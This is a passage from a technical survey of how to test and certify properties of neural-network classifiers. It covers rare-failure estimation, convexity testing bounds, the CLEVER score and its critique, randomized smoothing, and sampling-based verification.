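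This is consistent with the guarantee that Tit and colleagues prove. Their formula for the risk assumes that each replacement is an independent draw from all the inputs above the current level, which becomes true only as the number of random moves grows without limit. In the example, 50 moves are far too few. The zero-failure bound needs only independent draws from the original sampling distribution, which the checker controls. Splitting needs far fewer evaluations, but it also needs the network's scores to be well behaved, and someone who can only evaluate the network can't be sure that they are.

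Several later methods use more information about the network. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) adds gradients to the estimator. Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, run an adversarial search, draw more samples around the failures it finds, and weight the samples to correct for the changed distribution. They report accurate estimates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the method depends on the search succeeding and can't handle images as large as those in ImageNet. If the search misses a whole group of failures, the estimate will tend to be too low. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), a paper on self-driving cars, warns that underestimates of rare failures are dangerous and extremely hard to detect.

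The estimates can also be too high. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared methods on slightly altered MNIST digits, using a million plain draws per image to find the true failure rate. The average rate was 0.40%, but the estimate from standard subset simulation, a close relative of splitting, was 0.96%. Their own method measures how close an input is to known failures in a representation that a network has learned, and its estimates were almost exactly right. But a failure rate of 0.40% isn't rare, so this comparison doesn't test the method on the rare events it is meant for. They calculate that the savings become large at lower rates, and that an event of probability 10^−5 would need about 100,000 evaluations instead of ten million.

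Wang and colleagues also prove a bound, assuming that the estimate at each level is not too high on average. With 95% confidence, the final estimate is at most 20 times the true failure probability. A safety claim needs an upper limit on that probability, but this bound gives only a lower one, so an estimate of zero satisfies it however high the true probability is.

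## Convex regions: how many samples a test needs

The checks described so far can fail at a single input, where a gradient has the wrong sign or a label is wrong, but a violation of convexity always involves several points. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, so one labeled image can neither pass nor fail a convexity check.

Property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies how many points a check of this kind needs. Its algorithms are called testers, and in the basic version they can check only whether each point belongs to the set.

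### Convex or far from convex

Labels at random points can't show that a set is exactly convex, because a single missing point is enough to break convexity and random draws never hit that point. A property tester therefore only has to distinguish convex sets from sets that differ substantially from every convex set.

Chen, Freilich and colleagues (2017), in *Sample-based high-dimensional convexity testing*, measure this difference with the Gaussian distribution in n dimensions, where each coordinate is drawn independently from a standard bell curve. The distance between two sets is the probability that a random point lies in exactly one of them. A set is ε-far from convex if its distance from every convex set is at least ε. A tester must accept any given convex set, and reject any given ε-far set, with probability at least 2/3. Either answer counts as correct for a set that is neither convex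 nor ε-far. Repeating the test and taking the majority answer makes errors as rare as one likes.

A tester has one-sided error if it never rejects a convex set. It can then reject only when no convex set fits the labels it has seen, so every rejection proves that the set is not convex. A tester with two-sided error may occasionally reject a convex set, which lets it reject on statistical evidence.

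A sample-based tester receives random draws from the distribution, while a query tester chooses its own points. A query tester is adaptive if it uses earlier answers to choose later points.

### Four points in the plane

Suppose a tester learns that the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) in the plane belong to the set and that (1, 1) does not. The point (1, 1) is a weighted average of the other three, with weights ½, ¼ and ¼, so every convex set that contains those three also contains (1, 1). These four labels are enough to prove that the set is not convex. If the rejected point were (3, 3) instead, the set could still be convex, because the triangle with the three accepted points as corners fits all four labels.

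Labels contradict convexity exactly when a rejected point lies in the convex hull of the accepted points, which is the smallest convex set containing them. This easily happens in the plane, where one of four random Gaussian points lies inside the triangle formed by the other three about 35% of the time. For figures in a square with uniformly drawn samples, Chen, Freilich and colleagues cite an earlier result that a one-sided tester needs a number of samples proportional to ε^(−4/3), or about 460 times a constant for ε = 0.01.

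In d dimensions, it takes at least d + 2 random points to show that a region is not convex. *Two-sided convexity testing with certificates* (2023), which studies a related problem about finite sets of points, uses the same number of points to prove non-convexity. For 784-pixel images, that would be 786 points. Collecting that many is easy, but it is hard to get accepted points that surround a rejected one.

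### Why random samples don't contradict convexity

In the bounds below, 2^Ω(n) means at least 2^(cn) for some fixed positive c once n is large, and 2^O(n) means at most 2^(Cn) for some fixed C.

Chen, Freilich and colleagues prove that a one-sided tester needs 2^Ω(n) samples. Their argument concerns only the positions of the points:

1. A random Gaussian point x lies about √n from the origin.
2. If x is in the convex hull of other points, at least one of them must reach as far as x in the direction of x, because a weighted average can't exceed all of its terms.
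3. The component of another random point in that direction is a single draw from a standard bell curve. It reaches √n with probability below e^(−n/2).
4. With M points there are fewer than M² ordered pairs to consider. Unless M is exponentially large in n, it is very unlikely that any point lies in the convex hull of the others.

For any labeling of the points, the convex hull of the accepted points contains none of the rejected ones, so it is a convex set that fits every label. A one-sided tester must therefore accept, whatever the true set is.

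The published proof takes M = 2^(n/500), which is about three points when n is 784. The constant 1/500 is small because it keeps the proof simple. Averaging step 3 over the length of x gives an upper bound of ½M² × 2^(−n/2) on the probability that any of M points lies in the hull of the others. For a million Gaussian points in 784 dimensions, this bound is below 10^−106. The same calculation gives an even smaller bound for uniform random images.

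Chen, Freilich and colleagues describe a set built by dividing the space into 100 parallel slabs of equal probability and keeping every other one. This set is 0.49-far from convex. The maximum is 0.5, because the empty set and the whole space are both convex, and one of them is always within 0.5 of any set. Yet someone who labelled a million random points in 784 dimensions and looked for a rejected point in the convex hull of the accepted ones would almost certainly find none. This result is not evidence of convexity, because it would be the same for any other set. The test of Hanson's inequality at random pairs had the same defect.

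The paper's one-sided tester uses 2^O(n log(n/ε)) samples, about as many as the lower bound requires. It divides the relevant part of the space into tiny cubes and samples until every cube contains a point. It rejects if cubes along the boundary take up too much of the space, since a convex set can't have that much boundary. Otherwise, it draws new points and rejects if any is outside the set but inside the convex hull of the sampled points in the set.

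### Using statistical evidence

Allowing two-sided error reduces the number of samples needed to 2^O(√n log(n)/ε²). The tester first learns a convex set that fits the sample nearly as well as possible, then counts how often this set disagrees with the labels of fresh points. If the true set is ε-far from convex, every convex set, including the learned one, disagrees with it on at least a fraction ε of the points. On the slabs, the disagreement would be at least 49%. The learning step uses most of the samples. With too few, the learned set would also disagree with a truly convex set, and the tester would wrongly reject it.

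Chen, Freilich and colleagues also prove that 2^Ω(√n) samples are necessary when ε is below some fixed constant. They build random convex sets by intersecting 2^√n half-spaces (each is everything on one side of a flat boundary), with the boundaries about n^(1/4) from the origin. A sample point is outside the set if at least one half-space excludes it. With only 2^(0.01√n) samples, it is very unlikely that any half-space excludes two of them. The labels then look like independent coin tosses whose odds depend only on each point's distance from the origin. Random sets that are far from convex can produce labels with the same odds, so no algorithm can tell the two kinds of set apart from so few samples.

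### Choosing the points

Anyone who has a trained classifier can evaluate it at any point, so bounds for random samples may overstate the difficulty. *Lower Bounds for Convexity Testing* (2024), by Chen, De and colleagues, gives the example of monotonicity for yes-or-no functions of n binary features. A tester that chooses its points needs only polynomially many, whereas one that relies on random samples needs at least about 2^(n/2). Random inputs are poorly suited to testing monotonicity because in most pairs each input is higher than the other in some feature, so the two can't be compared.

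Three chosen points can be enough to show that a set is not convex, if two are accepted and the third, on the segment between them, is rejected. This test works very well on the slabs, because two random accepted points lie in different slabs 98% of the time, and the segment between them then crosses a rejected slab.

Checking whether the segment between two random points stays inside a region can fail to detect that the region is far from convex. *On testing and robust characterizations of convexity* (Blais and Bommireddi, 2020) gives an example in n dimensions, made by joining two truncated cones at their narrow ends, with radius 1 at the waist and 1.1 at both ends. Every convex body differs from this shape by at least an eighth of the shape's volume, but the segment between two random points of the shape leaves it with probability 2^−Ω(n).

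In high dimensions, nearly all the volume is near the wide ends, about 1.1 from the axis. Two random points at opposite ends lie in almost perpendicular directions from the axis, so their midpoint is only about 1.1/√2, or 0.78, from the axis. The segment between them therefore stays well inside the region as it passes through the waist. Blais and Bommireddi prove that checking the convex hull of random points also fails, even with exponentially many points.

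There are other easy ways to show that this body is not convex. If we pick a point on the rim of each end, both in the same direction from the axis, their midpoint is 1.1 from the axis, which is outside the waist. Blais and Bommireddi suggest a random walk, which would stay in one cone for a long time but spread quickly through a convex body. Their result rules out two natural tests but does not show that every test must fail.

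Chen, De and colleagues proved the first lower bounds that cover all query testers of a given type, again for the Gaussian distribution:

- A one-sided tester needs n^Ω(1) queries, meaning at least some fixed positive power of n, even if it is adaptive.
- A two-sided tester that fixes its points in advance needs nearly n^(1/4).
- A tolerant tester has to accept sets that are only close to convex and reject those beyond some larger distance. If it fixes its points in advance, it needs 2^Ω(n^(1/4)) queries for some choices of the two distances.

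The proof of the one-sided bound starts from a convex set much like the intersection of random half-spaces and places the violations of convexity just outside it. For each half-space, it takes the region of points that only that half-space excludes and adds most of it back, leaving out a strip that runs across a secret random direction. To find a contradiction, a tester must query points both inside and outside the strip of the same region. A tester is unlikely to do this with few queries and without information about the regions or directions.

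Before this work, no one had ruled out that a number of queries depending only on ε would be enough in any dimension. According to the paper, the best general algorithm is still the two-sided one that uses random samples, so the gap between the upper and lower bounds is very large. The tolerant version is probably the most relevant to trained networks, since training is unlikely to produce an exactly convex region.

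### How extra structure changes the answer

Ferreira Pinto, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning and Testing Convex Functions*, study real-valued functions instead of sets and assume a known Lipschitz constant L. They point out that without some such limit, finitely many samples reveal nothing about convexity, even in one dimension.

With the Lipschitz constant limited to L, a tolerant two-sided tester needs n^O(L²/ε²) samples, which is polynomial in n for fixed L and ε. Here ε is the root-mean-square difference between the function and the nearest convex function with the same Lipschitz constant. A Lipschitz function is close to a polynomial of limited degree, so the tester learns such a polynomial from samples, looks for the convex function nearest to it, and checks the fit on fresh points.

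The results also hold for uniform draws from a cube, such as random images. But the exponent grows quickly as ε shrinks, and the computing time is still exponential in n. The one-sided version needs O(L√n/ε)^n samples, and Ferreira Pinto and colleagues leave open whether a one-sided tester could avoid exponential growth. Even when the average difference is small, the class region may not be convex. If the score is nearly flat around the threshold, a tiny change in its values can greatly change the region's shape.

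Restricting the sets can help even more. *Sparsifying Suprema of Gaussian Processes* (2024) gives a tolerant query tester for convex sets of bounded width whose query count doesn't depend on n. Such a set is close to an intersection of a limited number of half-spaces, and an algorithm for testing those intersections already existed. *Optimal Sparsification of Gaussian Processes* (2026) obtains a tester in the same way. The hard convex sets of Chen, Freilich and colleagues contain a ball of radius about n^(1/4), so they exceed any fixed width once n is large.

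Some related properties remain hard to test even when the tester chooses its points. *Testing and Learning Convex Sets in the Ternary Hypercube* (Black, Blais and Harms, 2023) studies sets of points with n coordinates, each −1, 0 or 1. According to Chen, De and colleagues, it shows that a one-sided tester that fixes its points in advance needs roughly 3^√n queries to test whether such a set is convex.

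*Submodularity Is Barely Testable* (2026) studies functions with diminishing returns, where adding an item to a larger collection never gains more than adding it to a smaller one. It shows that every tester needs at least 2^(√n/5) queries for small enough ε, even if the tester is adaptive and has two-sided error. The best earlier lower bound was polynomial, and the new one nearly matches a known algorithm. But a bound that grows exponentially can still be weak at a particular size, and at n = 784 this one gives only about 49 queries. Most of the bounds for convexity have no stated constant.

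### From arbitrary sets to a trained classifier

These lower bounds are worst-case results, so any tester with too few points fails on some sets, but a particular network may be much easier to test. The hard examples have carefully arranged random boundaries, and we have little reason to expect training to produce anything like them. Someone checking a network can also use its scores, gradients and weights, while most of these theorems assume a tester that gets only labels. The weights may even allow a proof of convexity, which is impossible from labels alone, however many there are.

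The convex hull argument is harder to avoid because it depends on where the points lie, not on the set. It applies to any classifier tested only by labeling random noise images and looking for contradictions.

At best, passing a test shows, with some chance of error, that the region is within ε of a convex set under the sampling distribution. If fewer than 1% of random images fall in a class, its region is within 0.01 of the empty set, which is convex, so it passes a test with ε = 0.01 whatever its shape. This could easily happen with digit classifiers. The network that Borji and Lin tested put most noise images in class 8, so the regions of some other digits may have been this small.

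Rademacher and Vempala avoid this problem by measuring the difference relative to the volume of the set itself, and Blais and Bommireddi later use the same definition. The tester then needs random points from inside the set, which are hard to get for a class that random images almost never fall in.

Sapkota and Bhattarai wanted connected regions, but in two or more dimensions no class region is ε-far from connected, however small ε is. Its separate pieces can always be joined by tubes so thin that a random point almost never falls in them. Labels at finitely many points can't rule out connectedness either, because a thin path can always link the accepted points while avoiding the rejected ones. A useful check of connectedness has to use something besides labels, such as the gradients in the radial condition.

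## Guarantees for every input in a ball

Scores, unlike labels, can rule out thin tubes and small holes between the checked points if we know a limit on how fast the scores change. Suppose a score is 0.5 at some input and can change by at most 1 per unit of distance. It then stays positive at every input less than 0.5 away, so one evaluation covers the whole ball. The limit is hard to find. Estimates from sampled gradients can be too low, which makes the guarantee false. Adding random noise to the input and taking a vote over the resulting predictions sets the limit in advance for any network, but it produces a different classifier.

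### From passing points to a proof

Let h be the quantity a checker tests, and suppose the property holds wherever h is positive. Suppose also that h has Lipschitz constant L, so that h(x) and h(y) never differ by more than L times the distance between x and y. The checker finds that h exceeds a margin m at every point of a grid, and the grid is fine enough that every input lies within m/L of one of its points. For any input x, take a grid point y that close to it. Then

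h(x) ≥ h(y) − L|x − y| > m − L(m/L) = 0.

This proves that h is positive everywhere, so the result needs no confidence level. The margin is essential because if h is barely above zero at a grid point, it is guaranteed to be positive only very close to that point.

The number of points depends on the dimension. If we divide the unit cube in n dimensions into kⁿ equal cells, k along each side, and test the centre of each cell, the inputs farthest from a centre are the corners of its cell, at a distance of √n/(2k). If m/L is 0.1, k must be at least 5√n.

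- In 2 dimensions, k is 8 and the grid has 64 points.
- In 10 dimensions, k is 16 and the grid has about 10^12 points.
- In 784 dimensions, k is 140 and the grid has about 10^1683 points.

Arranging the points more efficiently would not help much. A ball of radius 0.1 fills about 10^−1437 of the 784-dimensional cube, so covering the cube at this distance takes at least 10^1437 points. The zero-failure bound requires far fewer points, but it only limits the probability of a violation.

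The points can also be random. *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (Lew, Janson and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for estimating the set of all outputs that a system can produce from a given set of inputs. The method runs the system on M random inputs, takes the convex hull of the outputs and pads it by a distance ε. If the system has a known Lipschitz constant L, and every boundary point of the output set comes from a boundary point of the input set, the padded hull contains every possible output with probability at least 1 − D(1 − Λ)^M. Here D is the number of balls of radius ε/(2L) needed to cover the boundary of the input set, and Λ is the lowest probability, across these balls, that a random input lands in a given ball.

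The same reasoning works for the unit square with m/L = 0.1. The square can be divided into 225 cells, each with a diagonal under 0.1, so if every cell contains a sample, every input is within 0.1 of a sample. About 1,900 uniform draws fill every cell with 95% probability, whereas a grid of 64 points is enough to put every input within 0.1 of a sample. In 784 dimensions, a draw lands in a given ball of radius 0.1 with probability at most about 10^−1437, so covering the space with random points is impractical too.

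This argument cannot certify the radial condition for a piecewise-linear network, because the gradient jumps wherever two linear regions meet. The radial product can switch from 1 to −1 over an arbitrarily short distance, so it has no Lipschitz constant. The score doesn't jump, so the argument works for statements about its values, such as that a slightly altered image keeps its class.

### CLEVER and its estimate of the limit

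To certify one image, a checker needs the limit only near that image. Let g be the network's score for the class it predicts minus its score for some other class. The prediction can switch to that other class only where g reaches zero. If g is 3 at the image and changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, the switch can't happen less than 1.5 away. The safe radius is the value of g at the image divided by L, the local Lipschitz constant, which is the length of the longest gradient of g in a ball around the image.

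One way to estimate L is to sample gradients in the ball and take the length of the longest. This can underestimate L but never overestimate it, because a sampled maximum cannot exceed the true one. If the estimate is too low, the resulting radius is too large.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried to correct for this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the height of a flood larger than any on record. By a classical theorem, if the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, settles into a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. The one with a finite upper end is called the reverse Weibull family. Weng and colleagues use that upper end as their estimate of L. Their score, called CLEVER, takes these steps:

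1. Draw 1,024 uniform random points from a ball of radius 5 around the image, and compute the length of the gradient of g at each one.
2. Keep only the largest length.
3. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima from 512,000 gradients.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and read off its upper end.
5. Divide g at the image by this number. The result is the score, capped at 5.

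For nearly all the images tested, a standard test of fit didn't reject the reverse Weibull distribution. This is weak evidence that the upper end is right, because the fit uses only gradients at the sampled points. A steep region that fills less than a millionth of the ball would probably not affect any of the 500 maxima.

The samples also lie almost entirely near the surface of the ball. In 784 dimensions, 99.96% of the points in a ball of radius 5 are more than 4.95 from its centre, and a uniform draw lands within 1 of the centre with probability 10^−548. The scores for MNIST networks were mostly between 0.7 and 3.3, so practically no samples fell in the region that the score describes.

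An attack can refute a score as a lower bound but cannot confirm it. If an attack changes the network's answer by moving an image a distance of 0.2, a score above 0.2 is wrong as a lower bound. On two ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 and MobileNet, the strongest attack refuted the score for at most 4% of images. On a third, Inception-v3, it refuted the score for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class, though Weng and colleagues found that the differences between the score and the attack distance were fairly small. The differences were larger for one MNIST network whose units had an upper limit on their output. When the target was the least likely class, that network's average score was 3.31, but the attack's average distance was 2.35.

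Weng and colleagues present the score as an estimate of a lower bound. It is useful for comparing networks, and a large gap between the score and the best known attack may suggest that a better attack exists. But the score can't certify an individual image.

### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018) objects in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His example takes an ordinary, easily fooled network and rounds each pixel up to the nearest multiple of 1/255 before the network processes it. Ordinary image files contain only such multiples, so the rounding changes nothing in practice. But the rounding function is flat except at its steps, so every sampled gradient is zero, and CLEVER's estimate implies that no perturbation could change the network's answer.

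A staircase function has jumps, so it has no Lipschitz constant, and CLEVER is meant only for functions that have one. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a very steep ramp. This gives the function an enormous Lipschitz constant, but samples almost never land on a ramp. If the ramps take up one part in 10^12 of each step, the chance that any of the 784 pixels in any of the 512,000 samples lies on a ramp is about 0.04%.

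He also argued that computers can produce the same effect by accident. Because they round numbers, some units can saturate until their computed gradient is exactly zero, and the user then gets a good score without any warning.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that the score is a tool for designers, who know what their network does to its input. A designer can therefore ignore the staircase when computing gradients, since its output is almost equal to its input. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two kinds of preprocessing that hide gradients. Neither inflated the average score when the target was the runner-up class. It was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 with coarser colours and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

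This answers the staircase example for someone who knows the staircase is there. Goodfellow had already allowed that a user who knows of such a problem and removes it may get reasonable estimates. His more general objection still applies, because the method cannot detect a steep region that the samples missed. The reply also introduced a version of the score based on curvature, but it requires the largest curvature in the ball, which is again estimated from samples.

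### How far off the estimates are

In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) measured the errors by finding the true constant with an exact solver. One set of networks had three hidden layers of 20 units and distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. For these, the solver covered all images in which no pixel changes by more than 0.1. The networks in another set had ten inputs and were trained on artificial data, and the solver covered the entire unit cube. The table gives the average error in L.

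| Method | Result compared with the true L | Error, digits | Error, artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest sampled gradient | Never above it | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER | Either side | −37% | +28% |
| Simplified version of the exact solver | Never below it | +39% | +362% |
| Product of the layers' limits | Never below it | +213% | +997% |

On the digits, extrapolating with extreme value theory recovered little of what sampling had missed. An L that is 37% too low makes the safe radius 59% too large. On the artificial data, CLEVER erred on the safe side, but a user who doesn't know the true L can't tell whether the estimate is too low or too high. On the digits, the simplified solver would give a radius that is 28% too small but is a valid certificate. It took 0.2 seconds, compared with about 20 for CLEVER and 70 for the exact solver.

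Jordan and Dimakis also proved that, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no fast algorithm can reliably approximate L for every ReLU network, even within a factor that grows almost as fast as the size of the network. This is a worst-case result, but the exact method is also impractical for large networks. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) compute upper bounds and give a test that can confirm when a bound is exact. Their optimisation problems are intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLU units, so they first construct a smaller network that behaves identically near the image.

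### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid estimating L by changing the classifier. Take any classifier f. To classify an image x, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, run f on the noisy copy, and repeat. The smoothed classifier returns the class that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy. (Earlier researchers had proposed the method, with weaker guarantees.)

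Let A be the winning class and p its vote share, the probability that f assigns a noisy copy of x to A. Suppose p is above one half and someone shifts the image by δ, so that the noisy copies scatter around x + δ. To show that A still wins, we must find the smallest vote share A could have at x + δ, over every f that gives A a share of p at x.

The shift makes noisy copies rarer on the side of x away from δ and more common on the side towards it. A therefore loses most if f assigns it everything on the far side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, makes this precise. Since A's share at x is p, the boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x in the direction of δ, where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. Seen from x + δ, the boundary is closer by |δ|, so A's share is

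Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ).

This exceeds one half exactly when |δ| < σΦ⁻¹(p), so the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p). For example, with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 1.16. If the image moves by 0.5, A keeps at least 90.8% of the vote. Cohen and colleagues prove that nobody can certify a larger ball from p alone, because the classifier could have the flat boundary.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it:

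1. It classifies 100 noisy copies and takes the most frequent class as its candidate.
2. It classifies 100,000 fresh noisy copies and counts the votes for the candidate.
3. It uses the binomial distribution to calculate a lower limit on p with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, it returns the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise it abstains.

The fresh copies in step 2 matter for the same reason that a checker has to choose a model before drawing the test points.

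If all 100,000 votes agree, the lower limit on p comes from the zero-failure calculation with 0.001 in place of 0.05. The probability of a dissenting vote is at most about 6.9/100,000, so p is at least 0.99993 and the radius is about 3.8σ, the largest the program can return with these settings. This maximum grows very slowly with more samples: a radius of 4σ requires about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ requires about 24 million.

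### Why one vote covers the whole ball

The program draws samples only around x. It doesn't need to test the other images in the ball, because the noise limits how fast the vote share can change. For any f, Φ⁻¹(p) has Lipschitz constant 1/σ, as Cohen and colleagues mention in a footnote that credits later work. A wins wherever Φ⁻¹(p) is positive. The certificate is therefore the covering argument with a single point, where dividing the margin Φ⁻¹(p) by L = 1/σ gives the radius σΦ⁻¹(p).

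CLEVER estimates the maximum gradient norm over a ball from samples, which can miss a small, steep region where the maximum lies. Randomized smoothing uses samples to estimate an average at one point, and the binomial confidence bound on that average is valid in any dimension. Rare regions where f is wrong have little effect on the average because noisy copies of the input seldom land in them.

The confidence level applies to each certificate separately. At 99.9% confidence, up to about ten of 10,000 certified images could have a false radius, and nobody would know which. Each of the other certificates holds for every image in its ball, including any that an attacker might choose.

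The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, so the original f may still misclassify x or an image very close to it. The networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained on two spheres made no errors on millions of random points but had errors close to typical points. Smoothing such a network could outvote those errors, but the network itself would still make them.

In practice, a program also has to estimate the vote from a limited number of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues' version abstains when the vote is too close, and otherwise returns the wrong winner with probability at most 0.1%. On ImageNet, it abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 copies of each, and on 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker could make it abstain much more often by moving each image, within its certified ball, to a point where the vote is nearly tied.

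The certificate shows only that the predicted class stays the same within one ball, not that the class is correct. With σ = 1, the largest possible radius is 3.8, and covering the cube of 784-pixel images would take more than 10^198 balls of that size.

### What smoothing costs

More noise allows larger certificates but makes the images harder to recognise. With σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier was right on 67% of unaltered images, and on 49% it was both right and certified to a radius of 0.5. With σ = 0.5, it was right on 57%, and on 37% it was both right and certified to a radius of 1. With σ = 1, accuracy fell to 44%, and the program could certify only 12% of images to a radius of 3.

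The original network must also learn to classify noisy images, or p will be too low for a useful certificate. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) count this requirement among the method's main drawbacks in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, because it prevents people from certifying a network they already have. Certification also takes a lot of computation; in 2019, one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a graphics card.

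In high dimensions, a ball of fixed radius allows only tiny changes per pixel if an attacker may change every pixel. An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution consists of 150,528 numbers, so changing all of them by the same amount stays within a radius of 0.5 only if that amount is at most 0.0013, or a third of one grey level. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that using other noise doesn't avoid this problem. For a wide class of distributions that treat every pixel independently and alike, the largest change per pixel that smoothing can certify shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions.

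For ordinary distance, the effect of dimension is less clear. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a bound for any continuous, symmetric noise: the certified radius is less than 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a fraction of the noise slightly larger than p. Gaussian noise in d dimensions has a typical length of σ√d, so the factors of √d cancel, leaving a limit of about 5σ. The radius therefore shrinks with dimension only if σ has to shrink. Cohen and colleagues argue that σ doesn't have to shrink for images, because a picture at higher resolution remains recognisable under more noise per pixel. This seems right for an enlarged photograph, but the argument doesn't apply to inputs whose features don't repeat each other.

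Smoothing is still widely used on large networks. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls it the state of the art in robustness certification because it scales to large networks of any design, and says it usually takes tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy samples. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security. One reason for caution is that the certificate covers only changes added to the pixel values, up to the stated length, and rotating a picture slightly can change those values by much more.

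To save computation, Lin and colleagues run the network only once per image. They approximate the network near the image by a linear function, work out how the noise would spread its outputs, and convert the result into a standard distribution over class probabilities. They then draw the samples from that distribution. On small devices this was up to 494 times as fast. However, the binomial limit accounts only for error in sampling from the approximate distribution, so the certificate is valid only if the approximation doesn't overstate the network's real vote share.

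They report stronger certificates than ordinary smoothing gives, which makes this condition more worrying. A vote over 100,000 noisy copies already measures p closely, so a correct method using the same network, noise and formula can certify little more, except where the vote is nearly unanimous.

A network with a known Lipschitz constant can be certified without sampling. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks in which no layer can increase distances, so L is at most 1 and a single evaluation gives a certificate with no chance of error. Their networks have one to two billion parameters, while earlier networks of this type had at most about 32 million. On ImageNet, they improve certified accuracy at a radius of 1 by up to 8% over the earlier networks.

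### Sampled ranges inside a verifier

Samples can also replace part of a proof. Suppose each pixel of an image may change by at most ε, so the possible images form a small box. A verifier based on linear relaxation calculates a range for each unit in the network that contains the unit's weighted sum for every image in the box. Where the range includes zero, the verifier bounds the ReLU between two straight lines. It combines these lines through all the layers to get a linear function that never exceeds the network's output in the box. If this function's lowest value is positive, the network's output is positive for every image in the box.

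The calculated ranges are often too wide. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* illustrates this with a small network whose inputs x and y lie between −2 and 2 and between −1 and 3. One unit in its second layer computes

2 ReLU(2x + y) + ReLU(4y − 3x).

The two terms can reach 14 and 18, so the simplest calculation gives an upper limit of 32. But they can't both be that large at once, and the true maximum is 20. By the last layer, the calculated range is −56 to 32, but the true range is −33 to about 19.

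The paper's method, PT-LiRPA, runs random images from the box through the network and uses each unit's smallest and largest observed sums as its range. For the unit above, the upper end would be slightly below 20. Narrower ranges allow tighter lines, so the verifier can certify larger boxes. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR networks, these boxes, certified with a stated confidence of at least 99%, allowed up to 3.62 times as much change per pixel as those from standard verifiers and up to 2.26 times as much as those from randomized smoothing. The method also gave answers on competition problems that exact verifiers had left undecided.

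A sampled range always lies inside the true one, just as a sampled maximum of gradients never exceeds the true maximum. The basic guarantee limits how much of the box gives values outside the sampled range. It does not limit how far outside those values may be, so the paper uses extreme value theory to bound that distance.

The number of samples needed for the basic guarantee does not depend on the dimension, but the gap between the sampled extreme and the true one does. For example, if a unit's sum s is the total change over all 784 pixels, and each pixel can change by up to 0.01, the true maximum of s is 7.84, reached when every pixel brightens fully. In random images the changes mostly cancel, so s has a standard deviation of 0.16, and the largest value in a million draws is about 0.79. The sampled range contains all but about a millionth of the box, but its upper end is only a tenth of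 the true maximum. The probability that a draw reaches even half the maximum is below 10^−139.

This can lead to a false certificate. Suppose the network's output is 5 − ReLU(s), which is −2.84 when every pixel brightens fully. With a sampled range of −0.79 to 0.79, the upper line for the ReLU is s/2 + 0.395. The verifier then computes a lower bound of 5 − 3.92 − 0.395, or about 0.69, on the output and certifies the box. Only a correction that made the range several times wider would prevent this, and a million draws give no direct evidence that one is needed. A theorem that supplies the correction has to assume how the values are distributed far outside the sampled range.

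The exact maximum of a first-layer sum is easy to calculate, so there is no need to sample this range. But sums in deeper layers also combine many inputs, and random changes can cancel there too.

The paper presents PT-LiRPA as a complement to formal verification. It points out that an exact verifier rejects a whole box if it contains even one violating image, however rare such images are. Their rarity matters when pixels vary by chance, but an attacker can deliberately brighten all 784 pixels together.

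## Proofs from the weights and properties built into the design

A certificate is a proof, with no confidence level, that a property holds at every input in a stated region. Researchers can get one by analysing a trained network's weights, as Liu and colleagues did for monotonicity, or by choosing a design that has the property for any weights. Both methods exist for the connected class regions that Sapkota and Bhattarai wanted, but the first is probably infeasible for networks the size of theirs.

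### One linear program per region

Take a network with two inputs between −2 and 2 and five hidden ReLU units:

g(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + ReLU(y) + ReLU(−y) − 1.5 ReLU(x − 1).

The first four units add up to |x| + |y|, and the fifth lowers the score where x is above 1. The radial condition is centred on the origin. Five units have 2^5 = 32 combinations of on and off, called activation patterns. Only six occur on a region with any area. For example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) can't both be on, which rules out every pattern that needs both. Each of the six gives one linear region.

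Where x is above 1 and y is positive, the gradient is (−0.5, 1), so the radial product is −0.5x + y. Finding its lowest value over this region is a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. The minimum is −1, at the corner (2, 0), so the condition fails, although it holds elsewhere in the region, for example at (1.5, 1.5). Violations fill 9.4% of the square. As a result, with a threshold of 0.75, the class region consists of a diamond around the origin and a separate small triangle at the right-hand edge.

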